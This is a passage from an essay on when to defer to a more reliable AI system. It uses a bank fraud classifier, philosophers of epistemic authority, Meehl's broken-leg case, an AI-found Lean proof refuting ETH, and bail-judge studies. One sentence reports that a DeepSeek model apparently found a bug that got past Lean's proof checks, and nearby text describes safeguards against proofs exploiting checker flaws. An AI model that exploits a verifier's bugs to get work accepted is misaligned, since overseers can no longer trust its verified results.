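p(claim | *a* and *r*) > p(claim | *a*)

Dormandy's conditions are that *a* and *r* are consistent, are logically independent, and don't make each other less likely. These conditions aren't sufficient for her conclusion. In the example of the well-calibrated score, the amount and the score could meet all three, and the probability of fraud would be 90% with or without the amount. Her conclusion holds when the authority lacked *r* or gave it too little weight, but the preemption view is least appealing in those cases.

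Jäger's other main concern is understanding. He thinks authorities should help people see how much their own reasons are worth, an idea that *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls a "Socratic approach". A classifier that gives no explanations is poorly suited to this. Its label may be good evidence that a reviewer has misjudged something, but it doesn't show her what she misjudged.

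### When the authority's answer seems absurd

Lackey's best-known objection to preemption is that if an expert's judgment replaces all your own reasons, you seem to have no reason left to reject an outrageous judgment, such as a doctor's advice to take 4,000 pills an hour for life.

In Grundmann's version of David Christensen's restaurant case, five friends are splitting a bill of €242. Paul works it out in his head and announces that everyone owes €450. The correct share is €48.40. Suppose Paul is the best of them at mental arithmetic. The case is then a useful test of whether his friends can still reject his answer if it replaces their own calculations.

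Grundmann thinks they can, because an expert preempts only reasons that belong to the expert's own domain. The friends may not rely on their own division, but they may use the general truth that a part can't exceed the whole. He describes three kinds of reasons that remain available:

- *Social evidence* is information about what other people think. If nobody else has ever heard of a prescription for 4,000 pills an hour, most doctors presumably disagree with this one. Even laypeople's opinions can count. Grundmann imagines 1,000 people, each barely better than chance at mental arithmetic, who independently reach the same result and so outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. On a yes/no question, 55 who were each right 51% of the time would be enough.
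- *Analytic evidence* comes from logic and the meanings of words. It lets a layperson reject a biological theory that contradicts itself.
- *Evidence from other disciplines* is what lets someone who knows some physics reject a forecast that it will rain potatoes.

According to Grundmann, these reasons are enough to reject the absurd judgment in six of his eight examples. The other two, including the pills, have variants in which they aren't. A patient in an isolated community, with no access to other medical opinion, would have no such reason to reject the doctor's advice, and he accepts that it could be rational for her to believe it. (She might still need more assurance before acting on it.)

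He has good reason not to let people reject whatever strikes them as absurd, because experts are often right about such things. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in studies about 85% of people don't switch. Similarly, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, but most people expect almost no gap.

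Still, the restaurant case seems to favour the total evidence view. If dividing a bill is within Paul's domain, it is hard to see why "a part can't exceed the whole" would be outside it. The simpler explanation is that the friends are nearly certain of this general truth, and Paul's record isn't good enough to outweigh that. A feeling of absurdity deserves as much weight as its own record justifies, which is a lot when people notice that a share is larger than the bill, but very little when they judge probability puzzles.

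A classifier with only two labels can't give an answer as strange as €450, but its label can look absurd for a particular payment. For example, it might label a transfer between a customer's own accounts as fraud. Even that label might be right, since a thief who has taken over her login may move her savings into her current account before sending the money elsewhere. In the disputed case, "fraud" isn't absurd, because a large transfer to a new payee is an obvious move for a thief.

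### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

Lange argues that preemption, which means replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment, is riskier with AI than with human experts. People may assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken their reasons into account, even if it never had access to them. They are also less able to reconstruct an AI's reasoning than a human expert's, so a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an AI's diagnosis may be left with no reasons she can state.

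He counts his default of deferring to a reliable AI as a form of the total evidence view, and gives four grounds for withholding or reconsidering deference. Each could arise in the payment case:

1. *Domain mismatch.* The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the AI. The payment might be in a format that was missing from the classifier's tests.
2. *Reliability undermining.* There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The bank might find that the classifier repeatedly flags honest first payments to notaries.
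3. *Conflicting authority.* A "comparably reliable" human or AI authority disagrees.
4. *Novel evidence.* The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider. The notary's confirmation would be one.

This rule is close to Grundmann's version of preemption, although Lange presents it as an alternative to preemption. Grundmann also restricts deference to the expert's domain, lets other experts' disagreement count, and exempts evidence the expert lacked. Someone following either rule would usually treat the disputed payment the same way.

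The reason-giving system disagrees with the classifier, so the team needs to know whether a system that is right 80% of the time is "comparably reliable" to one that is right 99% of the time. Lange doesn't give a threshold. Jäger remarks that someone who is right 80% of the time wouldn't normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, which suggests that those two are comparable. But the reason-giving system makes twenty times as many errors as the classifier. With even prior odds and independent errors, a single dissenting system would have to be much better than 80% to put the classifier's label in serious doubt:

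| Reliability of the dissenting system | Odds that the classifier is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24.75 to 1 | 96% |
| 90% | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 95% | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| 98% | 2.0 to 1 | 67% |
| 99% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

So on any natural reading, the 80% system isn't comparable on average. But it could be comparable or better for a particular kind of payment, such as the new format on which the classifier was right only 60% of the time. When the team applies this ground, it should therefore compare how reliable the two systems are on the kind of payment in question.

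The table also shows a weakness of a fixed list of grounds. The 80% system's dissent doesn't meet the third ground, so under Lange's rule the team defers to the classifier as if nobody had disagreed. But the dissent roughly quadruples the classifier's chance of error, which could matter a great deal when the team decides whether to make a phone call.

### Shared and new evidence about the payment

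The team can now sort what it knows by whether the classifier had it:

| Evidence | Did the classifier have it? | Preemption view | Total evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount | Yes | No further weight | Whatever weight the classifier failed to give it |
| A detail in the record that seems decisive | Yes | No further weight | Possibly a lot |
| The other system's answer | No | Counts as social evidence | Counts |
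| The notary's confirmation, if the team gets it | No | Counts | Counts |

The views agree that evidence the classifier lacked can still count. Under Hexsel's version of preemption, an authority's judgment doesn't screen off evidence that one has reason to believe the authority ignored. If the notary confirms the sale, even a committed preemptionist can take that into account.

New evidence can also make old evidence relevant in a new way. Suppose the notary adds that the price is €420,000 and that a 10% deposit is due this week. The customer is sending €42,000, which matches the deposit. The classifier had the amount of the transfer but not the price, so it couldn't have used this match.

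The disagreement is about evidence that seems decisive but that the classifier also had. Suppose a reviewer sees in the payment record that the receiving account is a notary's client account. She thinks no thief would send money there, so she is sure the payment is honest. The classifier had the same account details and labelled the payment "fraud". Should she trust her own reading over the label?

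Grundmann's *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* discusses a milder form of the restaurant case, in which two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a bill. One correctly gets $43 each and the other gets $45. The bill is conclusive evidence for $43, so Thomas Kelly thinks the friend who calculated correctly should become less confident but can still favour her answer. Grundmann thinks she should suspend judgment, because the disagreement gives her strong reason to suspect a mistake in her own calculation, and a mistake would look the same to her as a correct result.

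That argument is even stronger when the other side is much more reliable. The reviewer may have overlooked something, such as thieves who open accounts in a notary's name. But Grundmann also holds that weak evidence of someone's competence only partly preempts your own reasons. In another of his examples, Harvey has only overheard that Simon is good at arithmetic. When Harvey calculates that 13 × 13 = 169 and hears that Simon got 159, he can reasonably conclude that Simon made a mistake. A 99% record over 10,000 payments is strong evidence of competence, but 6 correct labels out of 10 on payments like this one is not, so a reviewer with no better evidence about the classifier can give her own reading more weight.

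Lackey has suggested following an authority except when you are sure that it is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, and that their ignorance is often what makes them sure. This is a good reason not to assume that the exception would help, but the bank can check by looking up past payments where a reviewer was sure from the record alone that the classifier was wrong, and counting how often she was right. If she was right more than half the time, making an exception for such cases would have reduced errors.

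### Finding out what the classifier used

Everything above depends on knowing which facts the classifier had and whether it weighed them well. Its lack of explanations makes this harder, but its inputs are easier to check than a human expert's. The bank can read the list of them, whereas Bocheński had no way of knowing everything his instructor had considered. If nothing on the list records a notary's confirmation, the classifier didn't have it.

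An omitted fact may still have influenced the label indirectly. The classifier may have no input for house purchases, but it may have one for earlier payments, including a surveyor's fee last month. If such fees usually come before genuine house deposits, the classifier could have learned to treat the payments that follow them as less suspicious. The team would then partly double count the evidence if it gave the house sale full weight. Confirmation from the notary would still add a lot, because people who pay surveyors often don't buy the house.

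Conversely, a classifier might not use a fact on the list. The bank can test this by changing the amount and running the classifier again. If the label switches to "legitimate", the amount made a difference. If the label stays the same, the change may still have affected the score without moving it across the threshold. Neither result shows whether the classifier gives the amount the right weight.

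A better test doesn't require looking inside the classifier. Suppose the customer wrote "house deposit" in the payment's reference field, which is one of the inputs, and that honest payments are 12 times as likely as fraudulent ones to have such a reference. The bank looks up past payments that the classifier labelled fraud despite a similar reference. With even prior odds, and leaving the other system's answer aside for now, there are three possibilities:

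- If 99% of those labels were right, the team should give the reference no further weight.
- If only about 89% were right, which is what dividing the odds of 99 to 1 by 12 gives, the classifier seems to make no use of the reference, and the team should count it in full.
- If the share was somewhere in between, the team should use that share. At 95%, for example, the odds are 19 to 1, which means dividing by about 5 instead of 12.

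The bank could include the other system's answer by counting only payments that it had cleared.

This count could settle much of the practical disagreement between the two views, because it measures how much a shared reason adds to the label. But it needs enough past cases, and there may be very few in which the classifier labelled a payment as fraud and a notary then confirmed a house sale. Lange suggests that users with new reasons can ask the AI for an updated assessment. That might work with the reason-giving system if it can take in new information, but the classifier has no input for what a notary says on the phone, so the team would have to weigh the confirmation without it.

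## What conclusive evidence does to the odds

The classifier never had the notary's confirmation, so the team can count it under both views of authority. How much it should count depends on how much more likely a confirmation is for an honest payment than for a fraudulent one.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The odds that the classifier is right start at 24.75 to 1. Evidence for "legitimate" divides those odds by its likelihood ratio, so the reason-giving system becomes more likely to be right only if that ratio is above 24.75.

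| Likelihood ratio in favour of "legitimate" | Classifier's chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83% |
| 20 | 55% |
| 24.75 | 50% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| Unlimited | 0% |

Even if a fact is twenty times as likely for honest payments as for fraudulent ones, the classifier would still be slightly more likely to be right. The more reliable the classifier, the stronger the evidence needed to outweigh it. If it were right 99.99% of the time, the starting odds would be about 2,500 to 1 in its favor, and even a ratio of 1,000 would leave it 71% likely to be right.

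In the last row, the systems' records don't matter. Suppose both systems are asked whether 8,051 is a prime number. The first, which is right 99% of the time, answers "prime". The second, which is right 80% of the time, answers "not prime, because 83 × 97 = 8,051". A prime number can't be the product of two smaller whole numbers, so this evidence would be impossible if the first system were right. The first system is therefore certainly wrong, and would be even if its record were 99.9999%. The second system's record doesn't matter either, because anyone with a calculator can check the multiplication.

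Evidence about a payment is rarely conclusive. A notary could be working with the thieves, or the caller could reach the wrong office. So the team has to ask how often a false story would pass the check.

### Working through the notary check

Suppose the team takes the notary's number from a public register, calls, and asks about the sale, the buyer and the account number. The check succeeds if everything matches. Suppose also that it succeeds for 95% of true narratives and 0.1% of false ones, and that a narrative is true exactly when the payment is legitimate.

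A success is then 950 times as likely if the narrative is true. It lowers the odds in the classifier's favour from 24.75 to about 0.026, which leaves the classifier 2.5% likely to be right. A failure is about 20 times as likely if the narrative is false (99.9% against 5%), so it raises the odds to about 494 to 1, or 99.8%. Here are the counts for the 2,060 disagreements expected in 10,000 payments:

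| | Reason-giving system right | Classifier right | Classifier's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 80 | 1,980 | 96.1% |
| Check succeeds | 76 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Check fails | 4 | 1,978 | 99.8% |

The 95% and the 0.1% are rates among disputed payments for which the reason-giving system has given an explanation of this kind, so multiplying the odds by 950 doesn't count its answer twice.

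How strongly a success counts against the classifier depends almost entirely on the assumption that 0.1% of false narratives pass. If 1% passed, the classifier would be 21% likely to be right after a success. If more than 3.8% passed, it would still be more likely to be right than wrong. The source of the phone number therefore matters. If the team dialled a number from the narrative, and half of all false narratives had an accomplice ready to answer, the classifier would be 93% likely to be right after a success.

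Asking about the account number matters too. Thieves who have broken into a buyer's email can wait for a genuine purchase and then send her new payment details in the notary's name. A notary asked only about the sale would confirm it.

The 95% pass rate for true narratives mostly affects what a failure means. If notaries were so hard to reach that only half passed, a pass would still leave the classifier just 4.7% likely to be right. But 40 of the 80 honest payments would fail, so a failure would be weaker evidence of fraud.

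A bank would struggle to establish a figure as low as 0.1%. If it tried the check on 300 false narratives and none passed, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, because the upper 95% limit in such cases is about three divided by the number of trials. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 false narratives with none passing. A bank with less data can still act on a confirmation, but it shouldn't treat the classifier's 2.5% chance of being right as a measured figure.

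### Evidence that only seems conclusive

The calculation for 8,051 assumed that the multiplication was correct. A person who multiplies by hand knows only that the result seems correct to her, which is weaker evidence. Likewise, reviewers know only that a document or a phone call seems to settle a case.

Suppose the evidence against the classifier seems conclusive to reviewers in 90% of the disputes where the classifier is wrong and in 2% of those where it is right. Their judgment then has a likelihood ratio of 45, which lowers the odds that the classifier is right to 0.55 to 1. The classifier is still 35% likely to be right.

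The classifier is right in 1,980 of the 2,060 disputes, and reviewers wrongly find conclusive evidence against it in 2% of those 1,980, or about 40. They correctly find conclusive evidence in 72 of the other 80, so more than a third of the cases they consider settled are mistakes. To bring the classifier's chance of being right in such cases below 5%, reviewers would have to be fooled in fewer than 0.2% of the disputes where it is right.

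This kind of error can easily outweigh the notary's. Suppose the check would pass only 0.1% of false narratives if everyone carried it out properly, but in another 1% of them the caller misreads the account number and records a match. The check then passes 1.1% of false narratives, so after a recorded success the classifier is 22% likely to be right instead of 2.5%. A more trustworthy notary would hardly reduce the error, but having the notary read out the account number, so that the caller has to compare it digit by digit, might reduce it a lot.

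A second reviewer can also help. If both reviewers found the evidence conclusive, and their mistakes were independent and equally rare, the classifier would be only 1.2% likely to be right. If the second reviewer instead repeated half of the first reviewer's mistakes, that probability would be 23%. The second reviewer should therefore examine the evidence before hearing the first reviewer's conclusion, preferably using a different method.

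Grundmann advises suspending judgment over the restaurant bill because of the same worry. Whether this is good advice depends on how often the friend has been wrong when certain and on how good the other side's record is.

### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known example of a fact that should override a reliable formula comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who argued in the 1950s that simple statistical rules predict human behaviour at least as well as experts do. Recht (2025) retells Meehl's original version in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going close to zero, however accurate the table has been.

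Meehl returned to the case in 1957, in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies that night, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and none turned up in the sociologist's sample. The sociologist can still use the fact with confidence, because a broken leg belongs to a larger, very familiar class of injuries that stop people from moving around.

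Meehl listed four features that make it safe to override the equation here. A confirmed house sale has them too, at least roughly:

1. *The fact is objective, and people can establish it accurately.* An X-ray shows whether a leg is broken. A notary's file shows whether there is a sale and which account the deposit should go to.
2. *Its connection with the outcome is almost perfect.* Hardly anyone goes to the movies on the day they break a leg. Hardly any payment is fraudulent if a genuine notary is expecting that sum in that account.
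3. *Its effect doesn't depend on the other factors.* The professor stays home however much he likes films. The deposit is legitimate whether or not the amount is unusual and the payee is new.
4. *The inference needs no doubtful theory.* Nobody needs a theory of personality to know that a broken leg keeps people at home, or a theory of criminal psychology to see what the notary's answer means.

Most reasons for overriding a classifier lack at least one of these. Suppose a reviewer phones the customer and thinks she sounds too relaxed to be the victim of a scam. Another reviewer might have heard it differently, and plenty of victims are relaxed because they believe the scammer. The inference also depends on a theory about how deceived people talk. The reviewer's impression could still be evidence, but with a likelihood ratio closer to 2 than to 1,000.

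The reviewer who recognised the payee's account as a notary's client account had an objective fact, but that fact may be far from perfect evidence of honesty. It was also among the classifier's inputs, whereas the sociologist's equation had no term for broken legs.

The broken leg case is consistent with statistical reasoning. Recht shows that if predictions are judged by their average score, the best prediction for a person depends only on how often the outcome occurs among people with the same data. Once we learn about the leg, Glotz belongs with people who have just broken a leg, and the 90% describes a different group. Meehl's main finding assumed that the expert and the formula had the same information, so it doesn't imply that an expert should ignore information the formula lacked.

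But Meehl wanted experts' skill at spotting broken legs to be checked independently. Once a clinician has turned a hunch into a definite prediction, he wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially". The bank can do the same by recording each override and the fact that prompted it, then comparing the override with how the payment turned out.

### A machine-checked proof against expert opinion

In October 2026, a proof found by AI overturned a belief that experts had held for decades in computational complexity, the study of how much time computers need to solve problems. One of the field's central problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a list of yes/no variables can be set so that every rule in a given list is met. Each rule lists three settings and is met if at least one of them is chosen. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so the time needed to try them all grows exponentially.

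The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that, for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponentially many steps, at least about 2ᶜⁿ for *n* variables.

Experts mostly believed ETH, though nobody had proved it. The complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch recorded their expectations on their blog, Computational Complexity. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow discussed several unproved assumptions, including a stronger version of ETH. He thought that nobody could be completely confident in them but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. Since refuting ETH would also refute the stronger version, he was in effect predicting that ETH would survive for a while too. In a note drafted in about 2024 and published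 in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch called ETH "widely believed". One of his reasons was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, though he added that this isn't mathematical evidence.

The experts also had a good record. In *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow argued that the vast majority of theorems in the field had turned out as people expected, with no major surprise since the early 1990s. So anyone who heard only that an AI disagreed with the experts about ETH would have had good reason to side with the experts.

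The AI's own record would not have changed that. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow noted that an earlier OpenAI release had solved 372 major open problems, but under 10% of those it was given. This is a success rate, not an accuracy rate, since an AI can fail to solve a problem without giving a wrong answer. Still, it gave no reason to expect the AI to succeed on any particular problem.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes ETH, with a proof checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. The number of steps the algorithm takes grows roughly like 2 raised to a multiple of *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). As *n* grows, that exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, which ETH ruled out. Anthropic published a second refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean proof. One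 of Anthropic's models had found the core algorithm independently, with no human input.

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow mentions both results and two simpler proofs that other researchers had already posted. He writes that he has not verified the proof himself but that ETH is "toast".

Bayes' rule shows why neither record mattered any more. Suppose experts are right about such conjectures 999 times in 1,000, so the odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of ETH. Suppose also that an AI had only a 5% chance of finding a refutation if ETH was false, and that there was a one in ten million chance of Lean accepting a refutation if ETH was true. The accepted proof is then 500,000 times as likely if ETH is false, which changes the odds to about 500 to 1 against ETH, before counting the second proof. The AI's low chance of success makes little difference because a false acceptance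 would be so much rarer.

A proof can be conclusive evidence even if it is badly explained, unlike the house-deposit narrative, which is fluent but inconclusive. Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* likewise describes the company's manuscripts as raw research data that outside experts would help turn into understanding.

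Refuting ETH has a more limited effect on the many results that depended on it. Researchers had shown that if ETH or its stronger version was true, other problems must also be hard. Fortnow points out that those conclusions may still be true. In terms of defeaters, the proof rebuts ETH but only undercuts the conclusions drawn from it.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker removes most of the human error that makes seemingly conclusive evidence risky. People can easily miss errors in long proofs, and often nobody checks the whole proof. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow writes that he assumes a new proof is wrong until he is convinced otherwise, but that he gave up on fully understanding some famous ones and had to trust their authors and other readers.

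When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, but the statement may not mean what people think it means. The Lean manual's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* treats these as separate questions, and Lean can check only the first. If someone had left a condition out of the formal definition of 3-SAT, Lean could have accepted a valid proof about a different and easier problem.

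In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's. He didn't assess the proof. According to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Lean version has the square of log log *n* where the paper has log log *n*. The exponent still grows more slowly than *cn*, so the weaker bound also refutes ETH.

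Checking the statement also shows that the theorem implies little about practical computing. Szeider calculated that the algorithm with the paper's best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the rules), which is more than any computer could store. ETH is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, and the proof settles that question without making any real 3-SAT problem easier.

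The strength of the guarantee also depends on which checks someone has run. Lean's editor displays a mark next to a theorem it has accepted, but the mark can appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result whose proof has a gap. A further command reveals such gaps by listing every axiom the proof uses. The manual recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might exploit a flaw in the software, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed. A trusted person writes down the theorem, the tool confirms that the submitted proof is of exactly that theorem, and several independently written checkers then examine the proof.

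These precautions have a practical basis, since an AI model from DeepSeek seems to have found a bug that got past Lean's editor, its normal build process and a separate recheck (Kudryashov and Rute, 2025). Even comparator assumes, among other things, that Lean's logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the trusted person stated the theorem correctly.

The bank's check has the same two parts. Even if the notary is completely reliable about whether there is a sale, the team still has to confirm that the sale is this customer's and that the money is going to the right account.

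### What one error shows about the classifier

Suppose the notary confirms everything, the money arrives, and the bank establishes beyond doubt that the classifier was wrong. The team must then decide how much to trust the classifier on the next payment.

If the 99% came from 1,000 tests with 10 errors, adding this case makes 11 errors in 1,001, and the classifier's measured reliability falls from 99.0% to 98.9%. In the next dispute, the odds in the classifier's favour would start at 22.5 to 1 instead of 24.75 to 1, which lowers its chance of being right from 96.1% to 95.7%. The reason-giving system's record changes even less, from 80% (800 correct answers in 1,000) to 80.02% (801 in 1,001).

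Even this small change is probably too big. The 1,000 tests were presumably a fair sample of payments, but the team investigated this payment because the two systems disagreed. Even if the classifier's overall reliability is exactly 99%, it is wrong in 3.9% of disagreements, so the team should expect to confirm an occasional error among them. If the bank kept adding disputed cases to its test results as if they were ordinary ones, it would gradually come to underestimate the classifier's reliability.

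The error matters much more if it reveals a kind of payment that the classifier handles badly. Suppose the team had thought there was a 5% chance that the classifier was right on only 40% of first payments to notaries, and a 95% chance that it was right on 99% of them. An error on such a payment is 60 times as likely under the first possibility (60% against 1%), so it raises the probability of that possibility from 5% to 76%. The classifier's expected reliability on the next first payment to a notary falls from 96% to 54%. If the two systems disagree about that payment, the classifier is 23% likely to be right, down from 86% before the error.

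If the bank instead traces the error to a clerk who typed the wrong country code, the team has learned very little about notaries. To learn more, it can count how many earlier first payments to notaries the classifier got wrong. Twenty of those payments would be better evidence than speculation about this one.

The experts' mistake about ETH raises the same question, because it wasn't their only one. Gasarch lists four of his favourite assumptions about which problems are hard. AI systems refuted three and proved the fourth, a record he calls "1-for-4". The field's record may have been excellent in general, but these results suggest it was much worse on claims that no faster algorithm exists.

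They don't show that it was right only a quarter of the time, though. Fortnow noted in 2018 that a single algorithm can show a problem is easier than people thought, while showing that it is hard means ruling out infinitely many. False claims of hardness are therefore easier to settle than true ones, so the claims settled first will include a disproportionate share of the experts' errors. P ≠ NP, the most famous claim of this kind, is still open and isn't in Gasarch's count.

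In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next. But he still believes that settling P versus NP will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

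## How often overriding the more reliable system pays

A confirmed house sale is a good reason to override the classifier on one payment. But the bank's reviewers face 2,060 disputes in every 10,000 payments, and they might find a seemingly good reason to override in any of them. So overriding is a policy with its own error rate, which the bank can compare with the error rate of never overriding.

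### The errors that overriding adds and removes

A team that always follows the classifier makes 100 errors per 10,000 payments, and reviewers can catch only the 80 where the less reliable system disagrees with it. The two systems also disagree on 1,980 payments that the classifier gets right, and overriding it on any of these adds an error.

Let *c* be the share of the 80 catchable errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of the 1,980 disputes in which they wrongly find a defeater. Then

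total errors = 100 − 80*c* + 1,980*f*

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the catchable errors, which removes 72. If they also wrongly find a defeater in 5% of the disputes where the classifier is right, they add 99 errors, and the total rises to 127, which is worse than never overriding the classifier. If they're fooled in only 1% of those disputes, they add about 20, and the total falls to 48. Overriding reduces errors only if reviewers are fooled in less than about 3.6% of those disputes (72/1,980).

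The same formula gives the results of some policies based on earlier examples. The percentages are *c* and *f*:

| When reviewers override | Errors removed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| In every dispute | 80 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| The narrative is convincing (90%, 30%) | 72 | 594 | 622 |
| They find a defeater (90%, 5%) | 72 | 99 | 127 |
| The evidence seems conclusive (90%, 2%) | 72 | 40 | 68 |
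| The payment is in the new format | 64 | 24 | 60 |
| They find a defeater (90%, 1%) | 72 | 20 | 48 |
| The notary check succeeds (95%, 0.1%) | 76 | 2 | 26 |

The new-format policy does fairly well without anyone reading a narrative, because the bank knows that the classifier is right on only 60% of new-format payments.

Overriding reduces errors only if *c* divided by *f* is greater than the starting odds of 24.75. That means more than half of the overrides have to be right. With the 5% false-alarm rate, 72 of 171 overrides are right (42%), and with the 1% rate, 72 of 92 are (78%).

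The more accurate the classifier, the harder it is to gain by overriding it. If it were right 99.9% of the time and reviewers caught 90% of its catchable errors, overriding would do more harm than good if they also wrongly overrode it in more than 0.36% of the disputes where it was right. Whether overriding helps therefore depends on whether people can be that selective.

### Clinical versus statistical prediction

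Psychologists have compared experts with formulas for about a century. Recht describes an early study of parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

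Burgess compared this score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions of success on parole were right about 86% of the time for the score, and about 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Predictions of failure were right about 51% of the time for the score, and about 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the score gave a prediction for every man.

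In the 1957 paper that explained when to override a formula, Meehl counted 27 studies comparing clinicians with statistical rules. The rule was clearly better in 17, the two were about equal in ten, and the clinicians were better in none. Later reviews found some cases where clinicians did better. Recht reports that William Grove and colleagues examined 136 comparisons in 2000. The mechanical method was better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in under 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, the statistical method did better in 52% and the clinicians in 10%.

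These results are a good reason not to replace a formula with unaided judgment. They are weaker evidence about overriding one, because most of the experts made their own judgments instead of correcting the formula's. A clinician who is less accurate than a formula across 1,000 cases might still improve its results by overriding it in five of them.

### Why the formula nearly always wins on average

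Recht thinks the result follows almost from the way researchers keep score. Sort all the cases into groups with identical data *x*. In each group, let *q* be the share with the outcome in question, such as fraud. If *S*(*p*, *y*) is the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y* (1 for fraud, 0 for no fraud), the group's average score is

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

Everyone in the group must get the same prediction, because nothing in the data tells them apart. The best prediction therefore depends only on *q* and the scoring rule. It is the more common outcome in the group if the score is accuracy, and *q* if the score is the Brier score, the squared difference between *p* and *y*. Recht uses the term *metrical determinism* for the idea that agreeing to judge predictions by their average score determines which method is best.

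Suppose 97 of 100 payments with identical records are fraudulent. Labeling all 100 as fraud produces three errors. If a reviewer has only those records and clears ten payments because they feel different, she should expect about 12 errors. She can expect fewer than three only if she learns something that isn't in the records.

The argument requires that there be a short list of possible outcomes, that the expert and the formula have the same machine-readable data, and that the future resemble the past. It also describes the best possible rule, which nobody knows in advance. A real formula has to estimate each group's rate from earlier cases, and it may have too few of them or be out of date. Recht notes that medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

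People have long disputed what such rates imply for a single case. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, he either will or won't, and someone who knew all the causes could say which. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied to a similar objection in medicine that if every patient were unique, a doctor's experience would be useless too, since it also consists of earlier patients.

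Allport is right that the 80% isn't a fact about the boy's character. But nobody making the decision knows all the causes, and 80% is a reasonable degree of confidence for someone who knows only about his home. The same is true of the payment. Because the classifier is right more often on average, a reviewer's feeling that this customer is different deserves no weight until someone has checked how often such feelings are right. But the better average doesn't show that the classifier's label is correct here, and it isn't a reason to dismiss evidence the classifier never had.

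Recht himself doesn't want the average to settle everything. People affected by a decision care about their own case, and doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out. This is a fair objection to letting a formula decide what to do with the customer's money. It is weaker when the question is whether the payment is fraudulent, because that question has a right answer and the team wants accuracy.

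### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Bail decisions are much closer to the bank's problem, because judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can reject it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The algorithm used facts such as age and prior arrests to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

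Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Counting how many overrides turned out well would not have worked, because judges differ in how many people they want to release, and a stricter judge can have fewer bad outcomes without predicting better.

The other problem is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers used the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the defendants they released show roughly how such defendants behave in general. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if every defendant below that score had been released.

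They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random, though the second figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 15.9% of the people the judges released missed court or were arrested. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have done so, which means the people they detained were on average slightly less risky than the people they released.

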